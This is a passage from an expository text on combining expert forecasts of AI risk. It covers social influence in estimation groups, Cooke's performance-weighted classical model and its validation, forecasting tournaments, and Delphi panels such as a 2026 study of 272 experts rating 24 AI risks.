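A panel that picks its hub at random beats the linear pool three times out of five, but its average squared error is 274, compared with 88 for the linear pool, because its error is so large when E is the hub. With thin tails, the panel does worse on both measures. For example, if the five estimates were 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% and the truth were 18%, only one hub in five would beat the linear pool.

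The five possible results average 19.4%, the same as the linear pool, so choosing the hub at random adds spread without changing the average estimate. This cannot reduce the average squared or absolute error, however skewed the estimates are. The preprint of *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* distinguishes the probability of coming closer to the truth from a comparison of mean squared errors.

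The reanalysis found smaller absolute errors under concentrated influence on heavy-tailed tasks, which a random hub cannot explain. Accurate people may have revised less, as they did in the equal networks, or people may have averaged geometrically, which would lower the mean of a group with a few very high guesses. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because Almaatouq and colleagues treat the average before communication as the case of equal influence and assume that any communication makes influence more concentrated. Part of the apparent effect of concentration may therefore come from communication in general.

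A panel with skewed estimates can correct for the skew more reliably by using the median or the odds pool than by relying on a hub. These studies compare the hub with the arithmetic mean. In the example, the median and the odds pool are both close to the assumed truth of 10%, and neither depends on who leads the discussion.

### Discussion against exchange of numbers

People in the equal networks saw only numbers, but in a conversation, a persuasive or talkative person can gain far more influence. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015) collected data on this in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*. Participants first estimated quantities such as how tall the tallest building is or what share of Americans die of a heart attack. Some of them then talked the questions over in an online chat.

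In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Joshua Becker, Abdullah Almaatouq and Emőke-Ágnes Horvát compared the two formats. They recruited 4,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and divided them into 200 groups of 20. Each group answered one of ten questions. In half the groups, members answered privately, chatted for three minutes, and then gave a final answer. In the other half, members saw a list of the group's answers and their average, and revised their own answers several times in the same total time.

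Their predictor of success is the share of members whose initial estimate lies on the same side of the group mean as the truth. They call this "truth-side share" *φ*. The reasoning comes from the star networks, where the group moves toward the one person with extra influence. This helps if that person's initial estimate is on the same side of the mean as the truth, and the probability of that is *φ* if influence is unrelated to accuracy. Discussion should therefore tend to help when *φ* is above one half and harm when it is below.

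The predictor is also connected to heavy tails. In a log-normal distribution where about two thirds of the estimates lie within a factor of 3.3 of the median, the mean is about twice the median, and about 73% of people are below the mean. If the median is about right, most people are on the same side of the mean as the truth, and a randomly chosen hub will usually help. If the truth lies above the mean, only 27% of people are on its side, even though the skew is unchanged.

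The researchers tested the predictor on data from the same four earlier experiments and on their new one. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the group mean came closer to the truth:

| Format | Earlier experiments | New experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of numbers, all trials | 61% | 45% |
| Discussion, all trials | 55% | 54% |
| Discussion, *φ* above one half | 66% | 69% |
| Discussion, *φ* below one half | 36% | 40% |

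Neither format had a clear overall effect in the new experiment. With 100 trials per format, 45% and 54% are both compatible with a true rate of 50%. But the effect of discussion depended strongly on *φ* in both sets of data. The effect of exchanging numbers was about the same whether *φ* was above or below one half.

An experiment can therefore appear to show that committees should talk, or that they shouldn't, depending on which questions the researcher happened to pick. In the earlier experiments, most members were on the truth's side in 63% of trials and on the other side in 29%. The new experiment used questions chosen in advance to give a more even split, 49.5% to 46.5%. This difference doesn't explain why exchanging numbers did worse in the new experiment, because *φ* had so little effect on that method. The researchers think chance could explain that result.

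The evidence that one format beats the other is weaker than the evidence that *φ* matters for discussion. In the new experiment, discussion looked better than exchanging numbers when *φ* was above one half, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. When *φ* was below one half, the two formats were statistically indistinguishable. The earlier data showed a clear advantage for exchanging numbers in that case, but those data came from different experiments with different questions.

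### Who talks most

To find out why *φ* matters, the researchers counted chat messages. Discussion was significantly more likely to improve the estimate when the most talkative person's initial estimate was on the truth's side. But talkativeness barely correlated with accuracy (−0.01 in the earlier data and 0.05 in the new experiment). If talking brings influence, then groups give influence to people who are hardly more accurate than anyone else.

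The evidence only partly supports this mechanism. If the mechanism is right, *φ* should matter more in groups where a few people do most of the talking. The data showed a difference in that direction, but it could easily have arisen by chance. The most talkative person is also more likely to belong to the larger side, so the test of that person's position partly repeats the test of *φ*. Message counts are also only a rough measure of influence.

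### The truth-side share in the running example

If the true risk is 5%, A, B and C are on the same side of the 19.4% mean as the true value, and *φ* is 3/5. If it is 40%, only D and E are, and *φ* is 2/5. So discussion would have a better than even chance of improving the group's estimate in the first case and a worse than even chance in the second, although the five people and their initial answers are the same.

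The panel can't tell which case it is in, because knowing whether *φ* is above one half requires knowing whether the truth is above or below the panel's own mean. If it knew that, it could move its estimate in the right direction without a discussion. The predictor is therefore much more useful for explaining past experiments than for guiding a panel's decisions.

An advantage of *R* is that an analyst can calculate it from the initial answers alone. A log-normal curve fits the estimates of A to E about 17 times better than a normal one, which would favor concentrated influence. But five answers are very few for judging the shape of a curve, and the shape alone doesn't show whether concentrated influence would help. If the truth is 40%, only two of the five hubs bring the panel closer to it than the linear pool does, despite the heavy tail. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that a group that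 regularly handles similar tasks could use its past results to decide how to organize itself. A weather service could do this more easily than a panel on catastrophic risk.

The rule of thumb also assumes that the group moves only a short way toward its most influential member. If the truth is 30% and E is the hub, E's estimate is on the same side of the group's starting estimate as the truth, but the consensus of 45.5% overshoots, and the error grows from 10.6 points to 15.5. People in the star experiments were less deferential and moved toward the hub without fully adopting its estimate, so the assumption is reasonable for those groups. It may be less reasonable for a panel led by a famous expert.

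### How far the results apply to AI risk

The participants were mostly lay people who spent a few minutes on questions with checkable answers, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. The experiment closest to professional forecasting tested financial forecasts and appears in Becker's (2018) dissertation, which has the same title as the 2017 paper. Together, the dissertation's two experiments support the claim that social influence can improve both individual and group accuracy under the right conditions. None of the experiments described here involved AI specialists estimating the probability of a rare harm.

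The link between accuracy and stubbornness is the riskiest finding to apply to AI forecasts. A participant who has just counted the candies carefully has a good reason to hold firm and a small cash incentive to be right. An expert on AI risk may hold firm because she has published a forecast, because her employer has a position, or because backing down in front of colleagues is embarrassing. She has also had little feedback that could teach her when to trust her own judgment, so this kind of firmness is weak evidence that her estimate is accurate.

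Discussion may be more useful to experts than these experiments suggest. Everyone looking at a picture of a candy jar has the same evidence, so conversation can pass on little besides opinions. On a risk panel, one member may have read an incident report or tested the system. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* acknowledges that conversation can do more than an exchange of numbers if a member has valuable information. A panel could share that information in writing without letting the member who has it dominate the conversation.

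Status probably makes discussion riskier among experts. The volunteers were anonymous strangers, so they could gain influence only through what they typed, whereas colleagues know who runs the laboratory and who needs a reference. The researchers suspect that influence is more unequal in organizations than in their chat rooms. If so, the result of a discussion would depend even more on who happens to be influential.

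The case for concentrated influence is weakest for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, whereas a guess at the number of candies can be a hundred times too high. The estimates of A to E are skewed as percentages, with a mean nearly twice the median. As log odds they are −3.9, −2.9, −2.2, −1.4 and 0.4, and are almost symmetrical, with a mean of −2.0 and a median of −2.2. Averaging log odds therefore avoids most of the skew that would make a hub attractive.

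The studies also overlap. The 2021 and 2022 papers reanalyse the same four data sets, so their agreement is only partly independent confirmation, and much of the evidence comes from the new experiment with 4,000 people. In October 2026, *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* reanalysed the star groups from the 2017 experiment to study how people respond to a hub. It left out the equal networks because the available data no longer show who was connected to whom.

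Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát recommend that groups that want to talk have everyone contribute equally. They also propose splitting a large group into small ones with overlapping membership, so that ideas can spread but nobody addresses the whole group. Both ideas follow from the theory and would be easy to try on an expert panel. The panel would need to record private estimates before talking, as all these experiments did, to learn whether talking had helped.

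## Weights earned by tested accuracy

In the chat experiments, the people who talked most were hardly more accurate than anyone else. An analyst who wants better evaluators to count for more can test them, a method called performance weighting. She asks questions whose answers she knows or soon will know, scores the replies, and uses the scores as weights when she pools the estimates she needs. The evaluators still answer separately, but their weights come from their test results rather than status or persuasion.

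### Cooke's classical model

The best-known version is the "classical model", which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Researchers have since used it to assess nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets.

Each evaluator first answers about ten test questions from their own field. For each question, they give three numbers: the 5th percentile, which they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below; the 50th percentile, or median; and the 95th percentile, which they think the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

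The calibration score measures how well the true values fit those bins. Let *N* be the number of questions, *sₖ* the share of true values that landed in bin *k*, and *pₖ* the probability the evaluator gave that bin. The analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* × [*s₁* ln(*s₁*/*p₁*) + *s₂* ln(*s₂*/*p₂*) + *s₃* ln(*s₃*/*p₃*) + *s₄* ln(*s₄*/*p₄*)]

where an empty bin adds nothing. *T* is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated evaluator would get a *T* at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 means that luck is a poor explanation for the misses.

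Calibration alone would reward an evaluator who gave enormously wide intervals, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the range that covers everyone's percentiles and the true value, and widens it by 10% at each end. If *rₖ* is the share of that range inside bin *k*, the score for the question is

*p₁* ln(*p₁*/*r₁*) + *p₂* ln(*p₂*/*r₂*) + *p₃* ln(*p₃*/*r₃*) + *p₄* ln(*p₄*/*r₄*)

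and the analyst averages it over the questions. An evaluator whose 5-to-95 interval fills the middle half of the range gets about 0.4, and one whose interval fills only the middle tenth gets about 1.8. The truth barely enters this score, so anyone can raise it by claiming more precision, at the risk of a low calibration score.

An evaluator's weight is proportional to the product of its calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Without the cutoff, evaluators could sometimes gain by misstating their beliefs. To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries each possible value, scores the resulting pool on the test questions as if it were another evaluator, and keeps the value that gives the pool the highest product. The final estimate is a linear pool with these weights.

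### Three evaluators and ten test questions

Evaluators A, C and E put the chance of the cyberattack at 2%, 10% and 60%. Suppose that they also answer ten test questions about cybersecurity, with these invented results:

| Evaluator | True values in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight (no cutoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.8 | 0.003 | 1% |
| C | 0, 2, 6, 2 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.099 | 23% |
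| E | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.331 | 76% |

A is overconfident. Six of the ten true values fell outside A's intervals, when only about one should have. C tends to answer too low, since eight true values lay above C's medians. Two true values fell outside E's intervals, which is unremarkable because a perfectly calibrated evaluator would do at least as badly as E (*T* = 0.89) 83% of the time.

A's answers are more than four times as informative as E's, but E's calibration score is about 460 times A's, so calibration determines which of them gets more weight. This is usually true in real panels too, because calibration scores often vary by several orders of magnitude, while information scores vary much less.

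The linear pool of the three estimates is 24% with equal weights and 48.1% with these weights. A cutoff that removes A raises the 48.1% to 48.5%, and one that also removes C leaves only E's estimate of 60%. The panel has followed E, as it did when E was the hub, but this time because of E's test results.

Ten questions are weak evidence for such a large change. If one true value had fallen below E's 5th percentile instead of just above E's median, E's calibration score would have been 0.31, and the pooled estimate without a cutoff would have been 37.4%.

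### One expert with all the weight

The cutoff often leaves very few experts with any weight. *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives the scores of eleven fisheries experts who answered fifteen test questions, such as what the biomass of walleye in Lake Erie was in 2011. Their calibration scores ran from 0.000002 to 0.76, and the chosen cutoff gave all the weight to the expert with 0.76. Two other experts had a higher product of calibration and information, but the cutoff applies only to calibration, so any cutoff that kept them would also have kept the expert with 0.76.

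Cooke's Classical Model can also give most of the weight to a poorly calibrated expert. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) reanalysed a panel on political violence in which all fifteen scored experts had calibration scores below 0.001. The model still gave one of them 98% of the weight, because the cutoff is chosen for each panel and doesn't have to meet a fixed standard.

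If one member of a panel gets all the weight, the panel is effectively a single evaluator, so it beats equal weighting only if that member is far more accurate than the others. Testing makes such a member easier to find but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

In Calleo's simulations, eight experts answered twenty test questions and then forty new ones. Weights with no cutoff reduced the error on the new questions by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. The optimized cutoff reduced it by at most 6%, and in one setting the error was slightly higher than with equal weights. The optimized cutoff concentrated the weight so heavily that the panels were equivalent to fewer than one and a half experts on average. These experts were artificial, and in one version half of them were badly calibrated, but the result suggests using test scores to reduce the weight of poor evaluators rather than to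 pick a single best one. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models. Equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong, and Cooke's weights helped more clearly when some were unreliable.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

In an early comparison of 45 studies, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that this is weak evidence because the researchers judged the pools with the same formula, calibration × information, and the same questions that they had used to set the weights.

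A fairer test sets the weights on some questions and scores the pool on others. Ideally the pool would be scored on the questions the panel was hired to answer, but those rarely resolve, so researchers split the test questions instead. Colson and Cooke (2017) review these attempts in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Another team later used the same method in two analyses and found a significant advantage across 28 studies but no significant advantage across 40.

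Testing performance weighting by leaving out one question at a time biases the test against it, as a coin example shows. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, the other gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two predicted the tosses equally well, so they get equal weight, and their pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who now gets four times the second's weight. The pooled forecast rises to 68% heads, and the analyst then scores it on the tail she removed. If she removes a head instead, the forecast falls to 32% and is scored on that head, so the method penalizes the pool on every question left out.

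Larger splits reduce this problem. Cooke divided the questions in half, and a team led by Justin Eggstaff tried every possible split. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions and scored the pools on the rest. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the 80% analysis to 530 experts and 580 test questions.

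| Analysis | Questions held back for scoring | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

The rows overlap, since the 49 studies include the 33. Even so, 42 wins out of 49 would be extremely unlikely if the two methods were equally good. Among the 33 studies, the performance-weighted pool's score ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 times the equal-weight pool's, with a geometric mean of 1.44 times.

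Performance-weighted pools outscore equal-weighted ones because their intervals are narrower, not because they are better calibrated. On the held-back questions in the 49 studies, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. In Colson and Cooke's data, their information scores were about twice as high, which corresponds roughly to intervals half as wide. When the two scores are multiplied, the gain in information outweighs the loss in calibration. A regulator who mainly fears being surprised by a severe outcome might still prefer the wider intervals that equal weights produce.

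The median of the performance-weighted pool was closer to the truth in 74% of Eggstaff's out-of-sample predictions, on a measure that doesn't reuse Cooke's formula. The 75 million predictions reuse the same few hundred questions, so their number is little evidence that the result is precise. Cooke co-wrote the two most recent analyses in the table, but the data are public and Eggstaff's team reached a similar conclusion.

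The splits test the weighting method, not the weights a particular panel ends up with. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 questions, and the researchers calculated the experts' weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight was 0 with some sets and 1 with others. Even if performance weighting works on average, a decision-maker has reason to doubt that it identified the best expert on this panel.

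### Are experts' differences stable?

Performance weighting assumes that someone who did well on the test will also do well on the real question. Psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubt this. As Rae and Alexander (2017) summarize their objection in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, test questions mostly measure how well people describe their own uncertainty. An evaluator who knows little about the subject but gives sensible intervals can therefore outscore a more accurate but overconfident specialist, and nothing shows that this advantage carries over to the real question. Cooke answers that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and that good calibration should carry over. His published reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), adds that the critics ignored public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015) responded in *There is Data, and then there is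 Data* that only experimental evidence could settle whether unequal weights are useful.

Cooke and colleagues then tested whether the differences between experts are just noise. If experts are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, it shouldn't matter who gave which answer. For each test question, the researchers shuffled the answers among the panel's members. They scored these scrambled "experts", repeated the process 1,000 times, and compared the results with the real panel. The real panel's average calibration score was above the median for the scrambled panels in 42 of 49 studies. It was above the 95th percentile in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The researchers estimate that noise may explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

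So most panels contain real differences between experts, at least within one sitting. This doesn't answer Bolger and Rowe's objection, because a lasting habit of giving intervals that are too narrow would produce the same result, and they already accept that people differ in how well they set intervals.

Another difficulty, Calleo points out, is that test questions often depend on a common driver, as when several concern terrorism in different regions in the same year. If the driver behaves unusually, an expert's answers may all be wrong together. In simulations with strong dependence, the standard score put up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts below 0.05, when only 5% should score that low. Conversely, someone whose general outlook happened to match that one unusual outcome would look skilled on every question and would pass the shuffling test. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 test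 questions in three real studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimate depends on how one models the dependence.

Geopolitical forecasting offers a different kind of evidence because the same people return each year. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, placed the previous year's best forecasters in their own group without telling them. That group had the best average Brier score every year they tried this, but its lead was not statistically significant in the season they report in detail. Cooke's weights improved the group's score slightly more, but that improvement was not significant either. Past accuracy probably predicts future accuracy on similar questions, but with groups of about ten the effect is hard to distinguish from luck.

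### Polls that weight forecasters by their record

Forecasting tournaments have far more data, because thousands of people answer hundreds of questions that resolve within months. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) used one to compare two ways of collecting forecasts over two seasons. Some participants, chosen at random, used a prediction market, where they traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, so the price served as the forecast. Others used prediction polls, where they stated probabilities, updated them when they liked, and received Brier scores. Some poll forecasters worked alone and others in teams.

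The market price was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. The team polls became more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had better past Brier scores and updated their forecasts more actively, and recalibrated the result, a step related to extremizing. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. The teams had up to 15 members, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*.

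This shows that a well-processed poll can beat a market, but not how much of the gain came from track records, because the researchers made several changes at once. Favouring recent forecasts helped considerably on its own for the Metaculus questions described earlier. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the comparison also left out the superforecasters, so the weighting could not draw on the most accurate people.

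Cooke opposes adding up Brier scores in this way. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times in 100 or every time, so the total doesn't show that the forecasts were badly calibrated in the second case. But the objection matters less for weighting, because if the coin always lands heads, anyone who noticed will have a far better total and get more weight.

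### Test questions for AI risk

Benchmark scores are the obvious test questions for an AI risk panel because they are numerical, they resolve within months, and new benchmarks appear almost as soon as old ones become too easy. Experts' forecasts of these scores have so far looked too low. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2026, the median expert expected that year's best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems, to be 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has scored 33% on one problem set. Problem sets differ in difficulty, so this score does not cleanly resolve the forecast, but it is more than twice as high. The misses in the Institute's 2022 tournament were in the same direction.

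Benchmark forecasts all depend heavily on the overall pace of AI progress. If progress is faster than most people expected, whoever was most optimistic about it scores best on mathematics, programming and science together. That may reflect insight, or one lucky guess counted many times. Calleo derives a limit for Cooke's format. If the remaining correlation between any two questions is at least *ρ*, the test is equivalent to at most 3.7/*ρ* independent questions, however many benchmarks the analyst adds. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about seven.

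Better questions would resemble the steps of the harm. Cooke and colleagues suggest describing the ideal experiment for answering the real question, then looking for related measurements that someone has made but not yet published. For the cyberattack, an analyst could ask the panel how many of 40 simulated company networks a model broke into during an unpublished exercise, or how much faster novices worked with its help. Developers and government testing institutes hold such results and could release them to the analyst after the panel had answered, so that no one could look them up beforehand.

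### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Skill on these questions may still not carry over to estimating the risk of catastrophe. Rae and Alexander distinguish people who hold private information, people who understand the causes at work, and people who are good at extrapolating from the past. Someone can forecast benchmark scores well by extrapolation alone, since scores tend to follow trends. Whether an AI system causes mass deaths depends on who gets access to it, what they want, how defenders respond and whether safeguards hold, and there is no trend to extrapolate for that combination. Rae and Alexander think all three kinds of expertise are weakest where there is little relevant history and nobody understands the causes well.

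Small probabilities are also harder to test. A panel on catastrophe may need to know whether 1% or 0.1% is the better estimate. If the true probability were 1% on every question, an analyst using the Brier score would need about 2,000 independent resolved questions before the gap between a forecaster who said 1% and one who said 0.1% reached twice its standard error. Benchmark questions hardly test the ability to distinguish between such small probabilities, because most forecasts on them are nowhere near 0%.

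It's also possible that weighting would change almost nothing. For any panel,

weighted average = ordinary average + cov(*w*, *p*)/*w̄*

where cov(*w*, *p*) is the covariance between the evaluators' weights and their estimates, and *w̄* is the average weight. If people with good records have the same spread of opinions about catastrophe as everyone else, the covariance is zero and the weights cancel out. The near-zero correlations in the 2022 tournament suggest that this is a realistic case.

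As the error formula showed, no choice of weights removes a bias that everyone shares, and the underestimates of AI progress look like such a bias. A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest answers, so if everyone is too low, the pool is too low. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, a pool that gave all the weight to the domain experts, the better of the two groups, would still have scored far worse than an answer of 50%.

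An analyst can try to correct a bias that the experts share by adjusting all their estimates. If a panel's benchmark forecasts have repeatedly come out at half the true score, doubling the next one is reasonable. For estimates of catastrophe risk, nobody knows how large the correction should be, or even its direction. Experts who underestimated how fast AI would improve may have underestimated how soon it could do serious damage, which would be a reason to raise their estimates. But they may also have underestimated how much it would help defenders, which would be a reason to lower them.

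## Delphi panels that have estimated AI risk

Experts on AI catastrophe can't yet be weighted by their accuracy, because not enough questions have resolved to measure it. Three panels whose estimates appeared in 2025 and 2026 therefore gave every member equal weight, but let members learn from one another before giving their final answers. All three used a version of the Delphi method, a compromise between pooling independent estimates and talking until everyone agrees.

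### Learning from colleagues without deferring to them

In a Delphi study, a facilitator asks each panel member the same questions separately. Members answer anonymously and give their reasons. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and members may then revise their own. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early application of the method in 1963.

Anonymity is meant to limit the effect of status. A member who reads "5%, because most companies patch this flaw within days" can't tell whether a famous professor or a junior analyst wrote it, so they have to judge the reason itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the largest of the three studies, argues that the procedure also removes disagreements that exist only because two people understood a definition differently.

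The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a Delphi variant with two rounds. Members study the question and answer alone, discuss everyone's answers with a facilitator, and then answer again alone. An analyst combines the second answers with a formula. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments, and members don't have to agree. For each quantity, they usually give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Choosing their own confidence level is supposed to make them less overconfident than filling in a fixed 90% interval.

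Participants in the IDEA protocol give up some anonymity so that they can talk to each other. They usually find out who holds which view, so their main protection from group pressure is that nobody has to defend their second answer in front of the group.

### What still influences the members

Removing names doesn't remove influence. Suppose that evaluators A to E, who start at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, revise their answers twice. Each time they see one summary figure for the panel and move 30% of the way toward it. The 30% is invented, but it shows how the result depends on what they see and who refuses to move:

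| Between rounds | Mean of final answers | Range of final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody revises | 19.4% | 58 points |
| All move toward the displayed mean | 19.4% | 28 points |
| All move toward the displayed median | 14.6% | 28 points |
| E stays at 60%, the others move toward the mean | 24.1% | 48 points |
| A stays at 2%, the others move toward the mean | 17.4% | 37 points |

Displaying the median instead of the mean lowers the result by almost 5 points, although no member has gained status. A member can also gain influence anonymously by refusing to move. If E does this, E's influence weight rises from 20% to 29%.

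These effects are much weaker than a hub's. When E refuses to move, the panel still counts as 4.7 evaluators, compared with 2.1 after two rounds of deferring to a hub. Delphi limits the damage partly through anonymity and partly by stopping early.

The facilitator's summary of the reasons is harder to model. The facilitator has to decide which arguments to put first and how much space to give each one. Every member reads the same summary, so a slant in it pushes many answers in the same direction, and averaging can't remove this correlated error.

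### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a three-round Delphi study that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

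For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario and for one with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organizations to reduce the risk. The points an expert gave to "catastrophic" are that expert's probability of catastrophic harm, and the study reports the mean, which is a linear pool with equal weights.

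These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Experts in the field | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
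| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapon design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had estimates of 10% or more.

The word "catastrophic" covers very different events. Besides a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, it includes comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The researchers acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally severe, and that experts may have had different ones in mind. One expert's 20% could be the chance of a very expensive year of cybercrime, while another's could be the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Their mean is then not the probability of either. (Tournament forecasts of much larger death tolls by 2030 are mostly well below 1%.)

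The 24 probabilities also can't be added or multiplied together, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't work for overlapping categories. The researchers didn't ask for a joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

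### What the interval measures

The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes uncertainty about the panel's mean, not about the danger itself. The researchers calculated it by bootstrapping. A computer repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the actual members, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and averages each new panel's answers. The interval contains the middle 95% of those averages.

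The result shows how much the mean might have differed if the researchers had recruited other, similar experts. With four times as many experts and the same mix of opinions, the interval would have been about 19% to 24%, even though the experts would have known no more about AI.

The experts' individual answers were spread far more widely than the interval. With about 120 raters, an interval of that width implies that their answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. Since no answer can be below zero, many were probably well under 21.5% and some far above it. The linear pool is sensitive to high answers, so a median or an odds pool might give a noticeably lower figure, which anyone could check using the public data.

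Bootstrapping also treats the members' errors as independent. If the errors of 120 experts had a correlation of only 0.1, the typical error of their mean would be 3.8 times as large as the bootstrap estimate, and an interval that accounted for this correlation would run from about 3% to 40%. A bias shared by the whole panel would add further error.

The paper notes that its figures summarize what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies, and that 10% is just a convenient reference level. The count of 18 risks is therefore fragile. The interval for false information starts at 8.9%, so another sample of experts could easily have put that risk below 10%. This caution is much less visible in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page for general readers. One headline states that 18 of 24 risk areas "carry" a probability of at least 10%, and the page adds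 that most risk frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable. Stronger controls may well be justified even if the estimates are much lower, but a regulator who uses 10% as a limit needs to know that the panel's mean can't settle whether a risk is above or below it.

### Who was on the panel

The researchers invited experts from a database of authors, conference attendees and professional referrals. They also recruited through nominations by colleagues, a public form for volunteers, and professional networks. They could track responses only for the database and the nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) took part. A substantial minority of the panel must therefore have come through the public form and the networks.

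Self-selection could raise the estimates. If half of all qualified experts would answer 10% and the other half 40%, and the more worried half is twice as likely to join, the panel's average will be 30%, compared with 25% among all experts. Bootstrapping can't detect this bias, because it resamples only the people who joined. The researchers expect volunteers to be more concerned than other experts. They also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters did.

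Snowball sampling, in which experts nominate others for the panel, is likely to recruit people whose errors are correlated, because experts tend to nominate those they work with. The panel also drew on a narrow range of sources. Among members who gave the information, 79% lived in Europe or North America, and only nine worked for frontier AI companies, which hold much of the unpublished evidence.

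Letting people rate only their own field avoids uninformed ratings, such as those a specialist in election law might give for malware. The researchers chose specialists over generalist forecasters because telling 24 technical risks apart takes detailed knowledge. But people often enter a field because they think it's important, and the ranking compares answers from different groups of people. If specialists in cyberattacks are more pessimistic about everything than specialists in discrimination, cyberattacks will rank higher even if the two risks are equal.

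One question went to all the experts, and it gives some idea of how much it matters that specialists rated their own field. Asked which three risks worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included power centralization, which agrees well with the severity ratings. But overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns and only twentieth in severity. The two questions differ in wording as well as in who answered, so the comparison can't isolate this effect. Asking every member to rate the same two or three risks would have shown which groups were generally more pessimistic.

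### What happened between the rounds

In later rounds, members saw bar charts of the panel's earlier answers, a summary of the written comments, and the comments themselves, without names. A language model drafted the summaries and the researchers checked them. One published summary, about AI systems that pursue their own goals, starts with experts who predict substantial or severe harm and ends with those who find the idea implausible. Nobody tested whether the reverse order would have led members to revise their answers differently.

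To save time, the survey also pre-filled each member's previous answers. A member who thought hard and decided not to change an answer would look the same as one who just clicked through to the next page, so stable answers are weaker evidence of conviction here than in a survey that starts with a blank form.

The text of the paper and its supplement doesn't report how far the answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell whether 21.5% was the panel's opinion from the start or the product of two rounds of feedback. They also can't tell whether the experts who dropped out differed from those who stayed. If people with unusual views were more likely to leave, the remaining answers would converge even if nobody changed their mind. A table of means and spreads for each round, restricted to the people who completed all three, would settle both points.

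### Two groups given the same tasks

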